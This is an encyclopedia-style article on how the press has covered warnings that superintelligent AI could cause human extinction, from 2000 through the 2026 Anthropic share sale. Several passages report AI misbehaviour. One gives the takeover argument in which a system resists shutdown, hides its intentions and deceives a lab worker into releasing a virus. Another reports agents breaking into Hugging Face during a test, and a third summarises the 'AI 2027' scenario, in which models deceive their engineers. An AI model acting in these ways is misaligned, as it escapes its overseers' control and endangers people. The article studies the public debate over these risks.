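# Warnings about superintelligent AI in the mainstream press, and the dispute over whether they are hype

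## What is being argued about

An extinction warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is a public claim that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. For about twenty years, such claims appeared mainly on mailing lists and internet forums and at small conferences. By the autumn of 2026 they were on front pages and evening news programmes, and some of the people making them worked at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. After a colleague resigned in protest that September, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that he and others there "really do earnestly believe" that AI could wipe out humanity. His own estimate of the risk was above 10% over the next ten years. *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), an opinion piece in Science and Culture Today, quotes him and treats such statements as insiders' panic.

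Ten weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the first day's trading briefly took the value above $2 trillion. Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before such a sale, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News quoted the phrase in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

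Reporters have to decide how to cover conflicting expert claims about superintelligent AI. The people who know most about the technology say it may kill everyone, and many of them stand to become rich from it. Others who know it well say the danger is imaginary. A Fox News column, which Formosa Deportiva reposted in Spanish as *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, argues that journalists who cover everything from politics to war can hardly be expected to know who is right if the technology sector cannot agree. The coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers", according to the summary above *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) by Linehan, the Irish Times' media columnist.

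### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A program that could do the work of both a tax lawyer and a chemist, without anyone rebuilding it for each job, would be a good candidate. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people can disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. The extinction warnings are mostly about superintelligence, which nobody has yet built. Hubinger himself called the risk from existing models low.

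A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Many staff at these labs worry about recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For example, a model might design and train its successor in six months, and the successor, being better at the job, might need only three. If the intervals kept shrinking, the systems could become far more capable than the people supervising them. *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, in the newsletter Big Technology, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build such a loop, but that it remains a research goal and may never work. Anthropic's prospectus describes a more mundane risk, that one model could pass its flaws on to the next, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

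"Existential risk" includes both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The distinction matters most when people give probabilities. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and published figures range from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). These figures often measure different things. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, said in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of the deaths that an extinction warning is about. A journalist could report either figure as his P(doom). Hubinger's figure is for the killing of all humans within ten years, while other people's figures have no deadline or apply only if somebody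 builds superintelligence first.

Big Technology calls all of these numbers guesswork and says that the percentages only make them look mathematical. That seems right but incomplete. Election forecasters also put probabilities on one-off events, but others can check their record on earlier elections. Nobody has such a record for the end of the world. A P(doom) is best read as a report of how worried someone is, which allows a rough comparison between people.

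### Who is doing the warning

The AI-safety movement consists of the researchers, charities, funders, writers and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity, is among its most alarmed members. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. Another group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts how AI will develop. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and also funds research, awarding $6.5 million in grants in 2015. The frontier labs employ a good part of the movement, including people like Hubinger who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

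That last group makes it hard to separate the movement from the companies, but Soares wants the labs to stop and they want to build. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the movement's fears, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, belongs on both sides. On the day of the share sale, he named losing control of powerful systems among the risks of AI and promised to take as long as necessary over safety. "The AI industry says" may therefore refer to a worried employee, a chief executive with shares to sell, or someone like Amodei who is both worried and a chief executive with shares to sell.

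AI-ethics researchers are a separate and often opposing camp. They study harms that are already occurring, such as biased automated decisions and surveillance, and many of them regard talk of extinction as an obstacle to their work. The label "safety" is not a reliable guide to which side someone is on. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was a safety engineer at OpenAI and now criticises the extinction claim. The linguist Emily Bender objects to how news organisations choose their experts. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, she complains that reporters are too quick to believe industry insiders, whether they are selling AI or dreading it, and that they ignore the industry's critics or pigeonhole them as sceptics.

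### The argument for extinction, and why others reject it

Those who expect the worst reason roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build machines that are smarter than people and pursue goals on their own over long periods, but nobody knows how to make sure that such a machine has the goals its makers wanted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a capable enough machine would have a reason to resist shutdown and take what it needed, even if it bore no one ill will. People would be in its way, and because it would be smarter than they are, it would hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. If it had improved itself quickly, they might have little time to notice. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a system deceiving a laboratory worker into making and releasing a lethal virus, while Soares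 thinks it could use an automated laboratory instead. Both were speaking to the press in a report that Vesti.bg carried in Bulgarian as *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*. Soares also said in the report that the most likely outcome was the death of every single person on the planet.

Others reject this mainly because they see it as a chain of suppositions, with no demonstrated route from today's AI to the AI in the story. According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, one contributor to MIT Technology Review found no realistic pathway from present-day capabilities to the death of everyone. Khlaaf goes further and says the claim is not scientific, because nobody can say what would disprove it. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, emphasizes the practical difficulty. He compares making a virus to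 building a Lego model without instructions, and says that tipping the pieces onto the floor does not assemble them. LeCun disputes an earlier step, as he sees no reason why an intelligent machine should want to preserve itself unless somebody programs it to.

Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the numerical estimates. Hubinger thought survival more likely than not, so he will not have been wrong if everyone is still alive in 2036. The objection is weaker against the individual steps, some of which people can test now. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing the goal of a test. The break-in is evidence about whether systems do things their makers did not intend, but it is not evidence that a system could manufacture a plague. The difficulty Xing raises is real for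 any machine of today's ability, but Soares answers that he is talking about a much more capable one. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how far intelligence alone can make up for a lack of hands, equipment and time, and no experiment has yet settled that.

### Four readings of the warnings

Most of the public dispute has been about the people giving the warnings. One explanation is that they are sincerely alarmed and say AI may kill everyone because they believe it. A second is that the warnings are a sales pitch, because saying a product is powerful enough to end the world advertises its power. Serazio (2026) takes this view in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, as does the technology critic Paris Marx in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. A third explanation is that the warnings are a distraction, because an imagined apocalypse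 draws attention away from what AI is doing now. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) includes data centres and weapons among these present harms. A fourth explanation is that the warnings are an organised campaign, and fill the news because a well-funded movement has worked to put them there.

The fourth has fewer outright advocates than the others. The AI critic Gary Marcus comes close to it. In remarks that Science and Culture Today reprinted, he calls the doomers "fabulous at getting publicity" and puts their funding at perhaps a billion dollars, but he does not claim that anyone directed the coverage.

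These readings conflict less than the dispute suggests. The sincere-alarm reading is about what the speakers believe, the distraction reading is about how their warnings affect public attention, and the campaign reading is about money and organisation. A movement can be organised, well funded and entirely sincere. The sales-pitch reading has a strong form, in which the purpose of the warnings is to sell, and a weak form, in which the speaker may also believe them. The summary of Serazio's article fits the weak form, since it says that extinction warnings "can double as" a sales pitch.

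### Sincere, true and useful

People in this dispute often confuse three properties of a warning. A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it, true if the danger is real, and commercially useful if it helps an AI company raise money, win customers or get the regulation it wants. A warning can have any combination of these properties.

| Sincere? | True? | Useful to the company? | An invented case |
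|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An engineer rightly fears her firm's new model, and customers conclude that it must be worth having |
| Yes | Yes | No | A researcher's sound warning persuades a state to halt the building of data centres |
| Yes | No | Yes | A founder dreads a danger that does not exist, and investors take his dread as proof of his product |
| Yes | No | No | An employee resigns over the same non-existent danger, and a big client cancels |
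| No | Yes | Yes | A chief executive talks up a risk that he privately thinks absurd, raises billions, and turns out to have been right |
| No | Yes | No | A finance director signs a risk disclosure that she thinks is nonsense; the risk is real, and buyers take fright |
| No | No | Yes | A start-up invents a menace to make a weak product look strong |
| No | No | No | A spokesman makes up a menace to get his firm into the news, and frightens off its customers |

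In much of the argument in the press, people judge whether a warning is true by the motives of those who give it. Philip Ball complains in Prospect of the assumption that the people making the technology must know best, which treats a sincere warning as a true one. The opposite mistake is to suppose that showing somebody profits from a warning refutes it.

The dispute is also about who benefits from the warnings. Big Technology argues that they are terrible marketing for the labs, because they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies must grow to justify their valuations. It says they are good marketing for the individual whistleblower, who may get podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a lobby group, but that this does not invalidate what he says. Some critics suspect that the labs benefit in a subtler way, through regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to suit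 themselves. In this case, the rules would preserve the leading labs' advantage over smaller rivals.

Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard the sorting can be. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Companies have to disclose their risks before selling shares, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common, so the length may not be a sign of candour. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) wondered in advance how the law firms handling the passage on extinction would word it. Mowshowitz thought the result too mild, with existential risk mentioned only briefly and the danger played down so that Anthropic would sound like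 a normal company. If he is right, the company did not think fear would sell its shares, or at least chose not to try it on investors. Yet the risks of AI also served as a selling point, because the filing, as Boston 25 News noted, presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing them.

Motives matter to the coverage because most reporters and nearly all readers cannot follow the technical argument and have to rely on testimony, so it is reasonable to ask what the witness stands to gain. Someone who can follow the argument may judge it without considering who is making it. Motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real, so a financial interest is a reason to give a warning less weight as testimony but not a reason to believe the opposite.

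## From mailing lists to open letters, 2000 to 2023

### The lists and the institute

During the 1990s, much of the discussion of machines smarter than people took place on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free humans from ageing, scarcity and most other limits. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, they included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. Yudkowsky later started his own list, SL4, to discuss superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000, and messages from that March survive. The history page of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded later, puts the start of SL4 slightly too late, at around 2001.

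On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity known since 2013 as MIRI. They meant to build a superintelligence themselves. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose they gave on its tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", meaning one with benevolent goals. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the institute was studying AI designed for recursive self-improvement and was starting to "evangelize" friendliness to other AI projects. Over the next few years he grew more worried about what a badly designed system might do, and by 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley to concentrate on the dangers.

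At this stage he wanted to persuade programmers, but he was making little progress even with the sympathetic ones. A former subscriber to SL4 recalls in *my recollection of how this all got started* that it became clear the members were "all too stupid to help".

### Bill Joy's essay

The mainstream press took up the subject before the institute existed. Five weeks after SL4 began, Wired magazine published a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of such ideas as science fiction. He now estimated that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, which seemed enough for an intelligent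 robot, and that an intelligent robot could make evolved copies of itself. He adopted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. Moravec's example was South America's marsupials, most of which died out after placental mammals arrived from the north.

Besides robots, Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). All three could produce things that copy themselves, and he thought a small group or even one person could misuse them without rare materials or a large factory. He proposed that scientists give up certain lines of research altogether, which he called relinquishment.

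Joel Garreau reported on the essay in the Washington Post on 12 March 2000, two days before it was due to appear on the web. His article ran on page A15 under the headline "From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction". Garreau found the prediction striking because it came from a man who had invented much of the technology rather than from one of its critics. Markoff (2000) similarly noted in the New York Times a day later that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Most of the coverage treated the three technologies together, but the Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened with a nightmare world "where supersmart machines force mankind into extinction".

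The essay then reached television, where Charles Gibson told viewers of Good Morning America that it was "being compared to" the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Joy himself had suggested the comparison to Garreau over the telephone. Virginia Postrel pointed this out in *Joy, to the World*, a hostile column in Reason that credited much of the attention to Wired's "hype machine". She thought Joy "the perfect authority to book on TV" because he was a well-dressed software celebrity with a simple message that research must stop. She did not doubt that he was worried, but she objected that a ban would require inspectors in every garage and basement on Earth, and that governments and rich eccentrics would carry on regardless. She set the "killer robots" aside and argued about the other two technologies.

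Three weeks later, Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy* that Joy's own industry was unmoved. Moravec told her that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology expert, thought relinquishment foolish because other countries would keep developing the technology. The physicist Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from Microsoft, had already told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. Wired had cheered on the digital age for most of a decade, and Brown and Duguid (2000) saw its turn "from cheering to warning" as a reason to doubt that the technology was unstoppable.

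The surviving mailing-list replies to the publicity are not encouraging. In *Luddites are everywhere!*, posted to the Extropians list, Clark (2000) called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to find it in the heart of Silicon Valley. When a subscriber forwarded Garreau's article to SL4, Greg A (2000), chief executive of Fact Technologies, answered that humanity might extend its control of the universe with the kind of technology his firm was developing.

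The essay was still "getting a lot of buzz" in July, according to Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership and noted that Joy had taken his concerns to CNN and to forums sponsored by the Aspen Institute. But Joy had no organisation behind him to supply the next story, and the one founded that month was trying to build what he feared. He had also written that "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers"; critics of the AI companies would later argue the opposite. In March 2000, national newspapers and breakfast television had carried a version of the claim that AI threatens human survival, more than twenty years before it became a staple of the news, and then dropped it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil are therefore not quite right to describe such worries as "once confined to science fiction".

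### Gathering a following

The movement spent the next decade or so looking for recruits. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, and LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* records that some of the first users came from SL4. Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to reason better would see the importance of AI safety and be more useful than SL4's subscribers had been.

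From 2006, the institute also ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The San Francisco Chronicle called the first one a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, the philosophy of using technology to overcome human limits. A newspaper reader would therefore have seen these people as a local curiosity.

By August 2011, the warnings had a fairly large audience but were still a curiosity. The Singularity Institute, whose offices that year were four apartments in Berkeley, reported in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) that about 1,000 people had attended its summit and that LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month. The plan listed Time, NPR and the New York Times among the outlets that had covered the summit, and described the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

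The plan helps show whether the later publicity grew out of a long press campaign. The managers did name NPR's All Things Considered, the technology site Gizmodo and "some documentary crews" as media targets, but these came eighth in a list of nine ways to find people and money. LessWrong, the volunteer programme and friendlier relations with philanthropists and humanists ranked higher, and the top priority for the year was to publish research. The managers wanted mathematicians and donors, and valued a general audience mainly because it might include some. NPR had broadcast a report on the institute that January, titled "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?".

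LessWrong's history page dates the forum's busiest period to 2011–13 and its low point to 2016–17. Activity was therefore falling just as newspapers began to cover the risks of superintelligent AI, a favourite subject on the forum. This suggests either that the forum had already influenced the newspapers by then or that their coverage never depended on it.

### Bostrom, Musk and Hawking

Bostrom's career best supports the first of these. He had belonged to the Extropians list and contributed to Overcoming Bias, but by 2014, when Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, he was a professor at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute. The book set out at length the case described in the previous section. It added the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a brilliant machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips and turn the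 planet into them. Little of this would have been new to a regular reader of LessWrong, but reporters could now attribute it to an Oxford philosopher without having to explain transhumanist mailing lists.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a dense book, and most people who heard of it probably did so through Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book became a bestseller. In October Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". When the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking in December about the new software that helped him to speak, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

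These remarks were short and alarming, and they came from two men who were world-famous for their intelligence, though neither was an AI researcher. Bostrom had needed more than 300 pages to make the argument, but most news stories relied on the speakers' fame instead of explaining his reasoning. Some publications covered the subject at greater length, including the Financial Times that October and The New Yorker a year later, in a profile of Bostrom titled "The Doomsday Invention".

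### The open letter of January 2015

On 12 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisers included Musk and Hawking, published an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". It had already circulated the four-paragraph letter at a private meeting in Puerto Rico. The more than 150 initial signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the founders of DeepMind.

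The signatories asked for research and did not propose stopping or slowing AI development. They wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and that it was worth studying how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". An accompanying twelve-page document sorted the work by the questions an engineer would ask: did I build the system right, did I build the right system, and if I built it wrong, can I fix it? Much of it dealt with near-term problems, such as who is responsible when an autonomous weapon malfunctions, or how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of a terrible accident against a large chance of a minor one.

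The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research". CNET, a technology news site, presented the letter as an attempt to protect mankind from machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the BBC's version a falsehood and accused technology reporters of lying to their readers. Its writer said these reporters read a document online, interview none of the people who wrote it, paste in old quotations from Musk and Hawking for context, and add a headline that evokes killer androids. He had phoned some of the people involved. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked on both documents, complained that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle" of AI taking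 over. He said one could worry about that, but it was "not that big of a worry for us".

The criticism of the BBC is justified, because asking for more research is not a pledge to rein it in, but it is too sweeping as a criticism of the press in general. The Guardian reported in its headline that experts were calling "for research to avoid AI 'pitfalls'", and the Independent's headline was similar. Both were accurate, although both also put Musk's name near the start. Three weeks later Bloomberg ran a story headlined "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So".

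Reporters had not invented the subject of superintelligence either, since the longer document ended with the questions of whether people might "one day lose control of AI systems" and what research would help to prevent it. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, had wanted wording that could unite people who feared extinction with people who thought such fears were giving their field a bad name. He succeeded, so the two groups could sign the same letter and mean different things by it. Reporters interpreted the letter according to the views of the two signatories they had heard of, who were firmly in the first group.

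Popular Science had to add an update almost at once. Musk had announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial, with the Future of Life Institute distributing the grants. In his video, he spoke of scenarios in which civilisation does not recover. The writer conceded that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

### Spring 2023

Coverage did not surge to the same degree in the years between, but the idea did not disappear. In the summer of 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill promoted a book on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions, and AI came up often in his interviews. An opinion writer for Fast Company Middle East offered what he called a cynical explanation, that a publicist for longtermism needed a danger that was "neither totally obvious nor cartoonishly absurd". The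 writer was guessing at a motive, and the publicity would have looked the same if MacAskill simply believed what he was saying.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program anybody could talk to, in November 2022 and a newer model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Four public warnings then appeared within ten weeks.

The Future of Life Institute's second famous letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they refused. The signatories raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation and asked whether anyone should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Musk signed again, as did Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, but so did Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The Centre for Media, Technology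 and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) puts the total at more than 30,000 experts, but not all the signatories were experts, because members of the public could add their names online. Several researchers in AI ethics replied that the letter ignored harms that were already happening. No large laboratory announced a pause.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in Time magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Without a ban, he expected that "literally everyone on Earth will die". This was the doctrine of the mailing lists, published without softening in a mainstream magazine. The next day, a Fox News reporter read his prediction out at a White House briefing, and the press secretary,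 Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed.

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at, because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks from which systems like ChatGPT descend. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The coverage called him the "godfather of AI". Garreau and Markoff had told a similar story about Joy, of an inventor turning against his invention, but Hinton had a far better claim to have invented the technology he was warning about. He also took care not to blame Google, which he said had acted responsibly.

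The last and shortest of the four came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity, published a 22-word statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement. The organisers said people still found it hard to speak up about the most extreme risks, and they wanted to make it easier.

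Hundreds of people signed the statement, including more than 100 professors of AI. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It was the first time the heads of the three leading laboratories had jointly signed an extinction warning. Signing was easy in one respect, because the statement called for a "global priority" without proposing a policy. It did not commit anyone to stop, slow down or submit to any particular law.

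### How the statement went down

Headline writers did not need to exaggerate this time, because the New York Times and the Washington Post could quote "Risk of Extinction" from the statement itself. In 2015 they had to find extinction in the small print or take it from Hawking. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and said the government was looking at it very carefully. His government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. When Jean-Pierre was asked about AI again in the White House briefing room, she did not laugh, and said the country had to mitigate the technology's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Other newspapers soon published suspicions that the company heads were acting in their own interest.

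A writer for CNN's media newsletter, Reliable Sources, complained that newsrooms had treated the statement as "just another headline" and that some large news organisations had left it off their homepages. Popular Science had made the opposite complaint eight years earlier. The coverage reminded the CNN writer of early 2020, when editors ran stories about a virus spreading abroad but did not grasp what it meant until hospitals were filling up. Experts were now warning of human extinction, and the writer thought the coverage was far less urgent than the warning.

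The newsletter gave no count of stories or homepages, so this is one observer's impression. Within two weeks other journalists had formed a different one. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven was struck by how many prominent people had joined in, and asked why it was happening now. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told him, "Ghost stories are contagious." A newsletter that OODA Loop reposted drew on his article and remarked, "What was once an extreme view is now a mainstream talking point".

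Both impressions can be accurate, because an editor can run many stories about extinction and still give each one only as much space as a product launch. The two sides disagree about how much coverage the story deserved. A place halfway down the homepage was absurdly low if the signatories were right, but already too prominent if Whittaker was right. Similarly, a Popular Science writer complained of shrill reporting in 2015 partly because he was sure there was little cause for alarm. Reporters who don't know which side is right can't settle the dispute by changing how prominently they run the story.

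### What had changed since 2015

Musk and Hawking dominated coverage of the warnings in 2014 and 2015, and sceptics could object, as Popular Science did, that neither worked in the field. By the summer of 2023 the people in the headlines were Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of the laboratories, so sceptics had to argue instead that they were mistaken about their own subject or had a commercial interest in the warnings.

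The signatories changed less between 2015 and 2023 than the headlines did. Russell, Norvig and Hassabis had all signed the 2015 letter, and reporters could have led with any of them. But some scientists had also changed their public stance. Selman, who had told Popular Science that an AI takeover was not a big worry, signed the extinction statement in 2023. So did Kurzweil, whose cheerful talk in a hotel bar had frightened Joy a quarter of a century earlier. Their signatures don't show that they thought extinction was likely, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could sign in good conscience. Selman could have signed without believing that the press had been right in 2015. Still, the 2015 organisers had avoided the word "extinction" to keep their coalition together, and in 2023 hundreds of experts signed a sentence that centred on it.

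The other difference was ChatGPT. In his essay, Joy admitted that he had never had the feeling of designing an intelligent machine, and his readers had never used one. In 2015 readers still had to take the possibility on trust. By 2023 millions of them had asked a chatbot for a poem or a cover letter and had seen it do something they had assumed only people could do. According to the newsletter on OODA Loop, stories about chatbots writing funny sea shanties gave way to stories about human extinction within six months. ChatGPT made it easier to believe that machines might come to match people at intellectual work, though a program's ability to write sea shanties is no evidence that a later one will kill anybody. It also gave editors a timely reason to run the story.

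It is hard to say whether respected insiders or popular products mattered more, because the two were not independent. The new models were part of what changed Hinton's mind, and the pause letter used GPT-4 as its benchmark. Joy had a distinguished career, an apocalyptic message and television bookings, but the story still faded, which suggests that a respected insider was not enough to sustain it. A popular product was not enough either. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in March 2026 that people had started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. Nate Soares of MIRI kept talking about it, and spent part of the lull writing a book.

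## How the press received the movement's books, scenarios and films

### MIRI turns to the public

Soares's book was part of a plan that his charity, MIRI, had been working out since 2023. For most of its history, MIRI had done technical research and spoken mainly to the few people who might help with it. At the end of 2020, Soares judged that its latest research programme had "largely failed". Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the new strategy was "death with dignity".

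The public response to ChatGPT gave MIRI more hope than its research had. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in a strategy update that he had less hope than before of anyone finding a technical solution in time, but that politicians and the public had taken MIRI's argument better than he expected. Yudkowsky's article in Time had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their P(doom). Bourgon still thought a political effort was very unlikely to save anyone, but it looked better to him than any other plan he knew of.

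In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy aimed at persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The communications manager mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, but also the advisers they trust and the voters they have to please. Several people had advised the manager to be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already found respectable and save credibility for later. The manager decided against this, partly because plenty of other organisations were already doing it, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. The manager also thought audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. Most important, the manager thought a moderate warning would not persuade anyone to take a step as drastic as closing down an industry.

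The strategy divided MIRI's output into "rock" (books and websites that would stay useful for years) and "wave" (interviews and posts that would last only as long as the day's news). Someone might hear of the danger on a talk show, look it up, find a book, and then follow the institute on social media. MIRI decided to start with the rock, including "a short, powerful book for general audiences". It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky.

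### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a fictional history in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman within about three years. Chinese spies steal the technology, and engineers at the leading American laboratory discover that their models are deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the laboratory presses on and its AI kills everyone. In the other, the laboratory slows down and people survive.

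The scenario's central prediction was that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It was based on trends, war games, expert comments and its writers' experience, according to the summary that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Manuel called it the best-researched account of a plausible AGI disaster and suggested sharing it with newcomers and sceptics.

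Reporters had a good reason to take Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, seriously. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, and OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 after a public quarrel. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on the old post might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was not neutral, since he co-wrote the scenario, but few forecasters in this field had any record at all.

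The New York Times ran a column on the scenario as soon as it came out, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the column as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In it, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Within two weeks he and a colleague were guests on a podcast from Lawfare, an American site about law and national security. The introduction to the episode, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), said the scenario had already attracted a lot of attention. This coverage shows that journalists noticed the scenario, but not how many people read it.

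The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times and introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat said reading the report had given him about two hours of dark thoughts about the future. He had not found a flaw in it, but he put it out of his mind when he had to attend to tariffs, the choice of a new pope and his children.

In the hostile *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, Gyges argued that the story failed on its own terms because only someone already deeply invested in AI safety would conclude that safety was its most important theme. One of its authors had rewritten it to be more entertaining, and Gyges suspected that this was why thriller material about an arms race with China overwhelmed everything else. Gyges also remarked that anyone trying to get forty billion dollars for OpenAI out of credulous investors could just read "AI 2027" aloud to them. These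 objections concern the story's emphasis and how people might use it, not whether the forecast is right.

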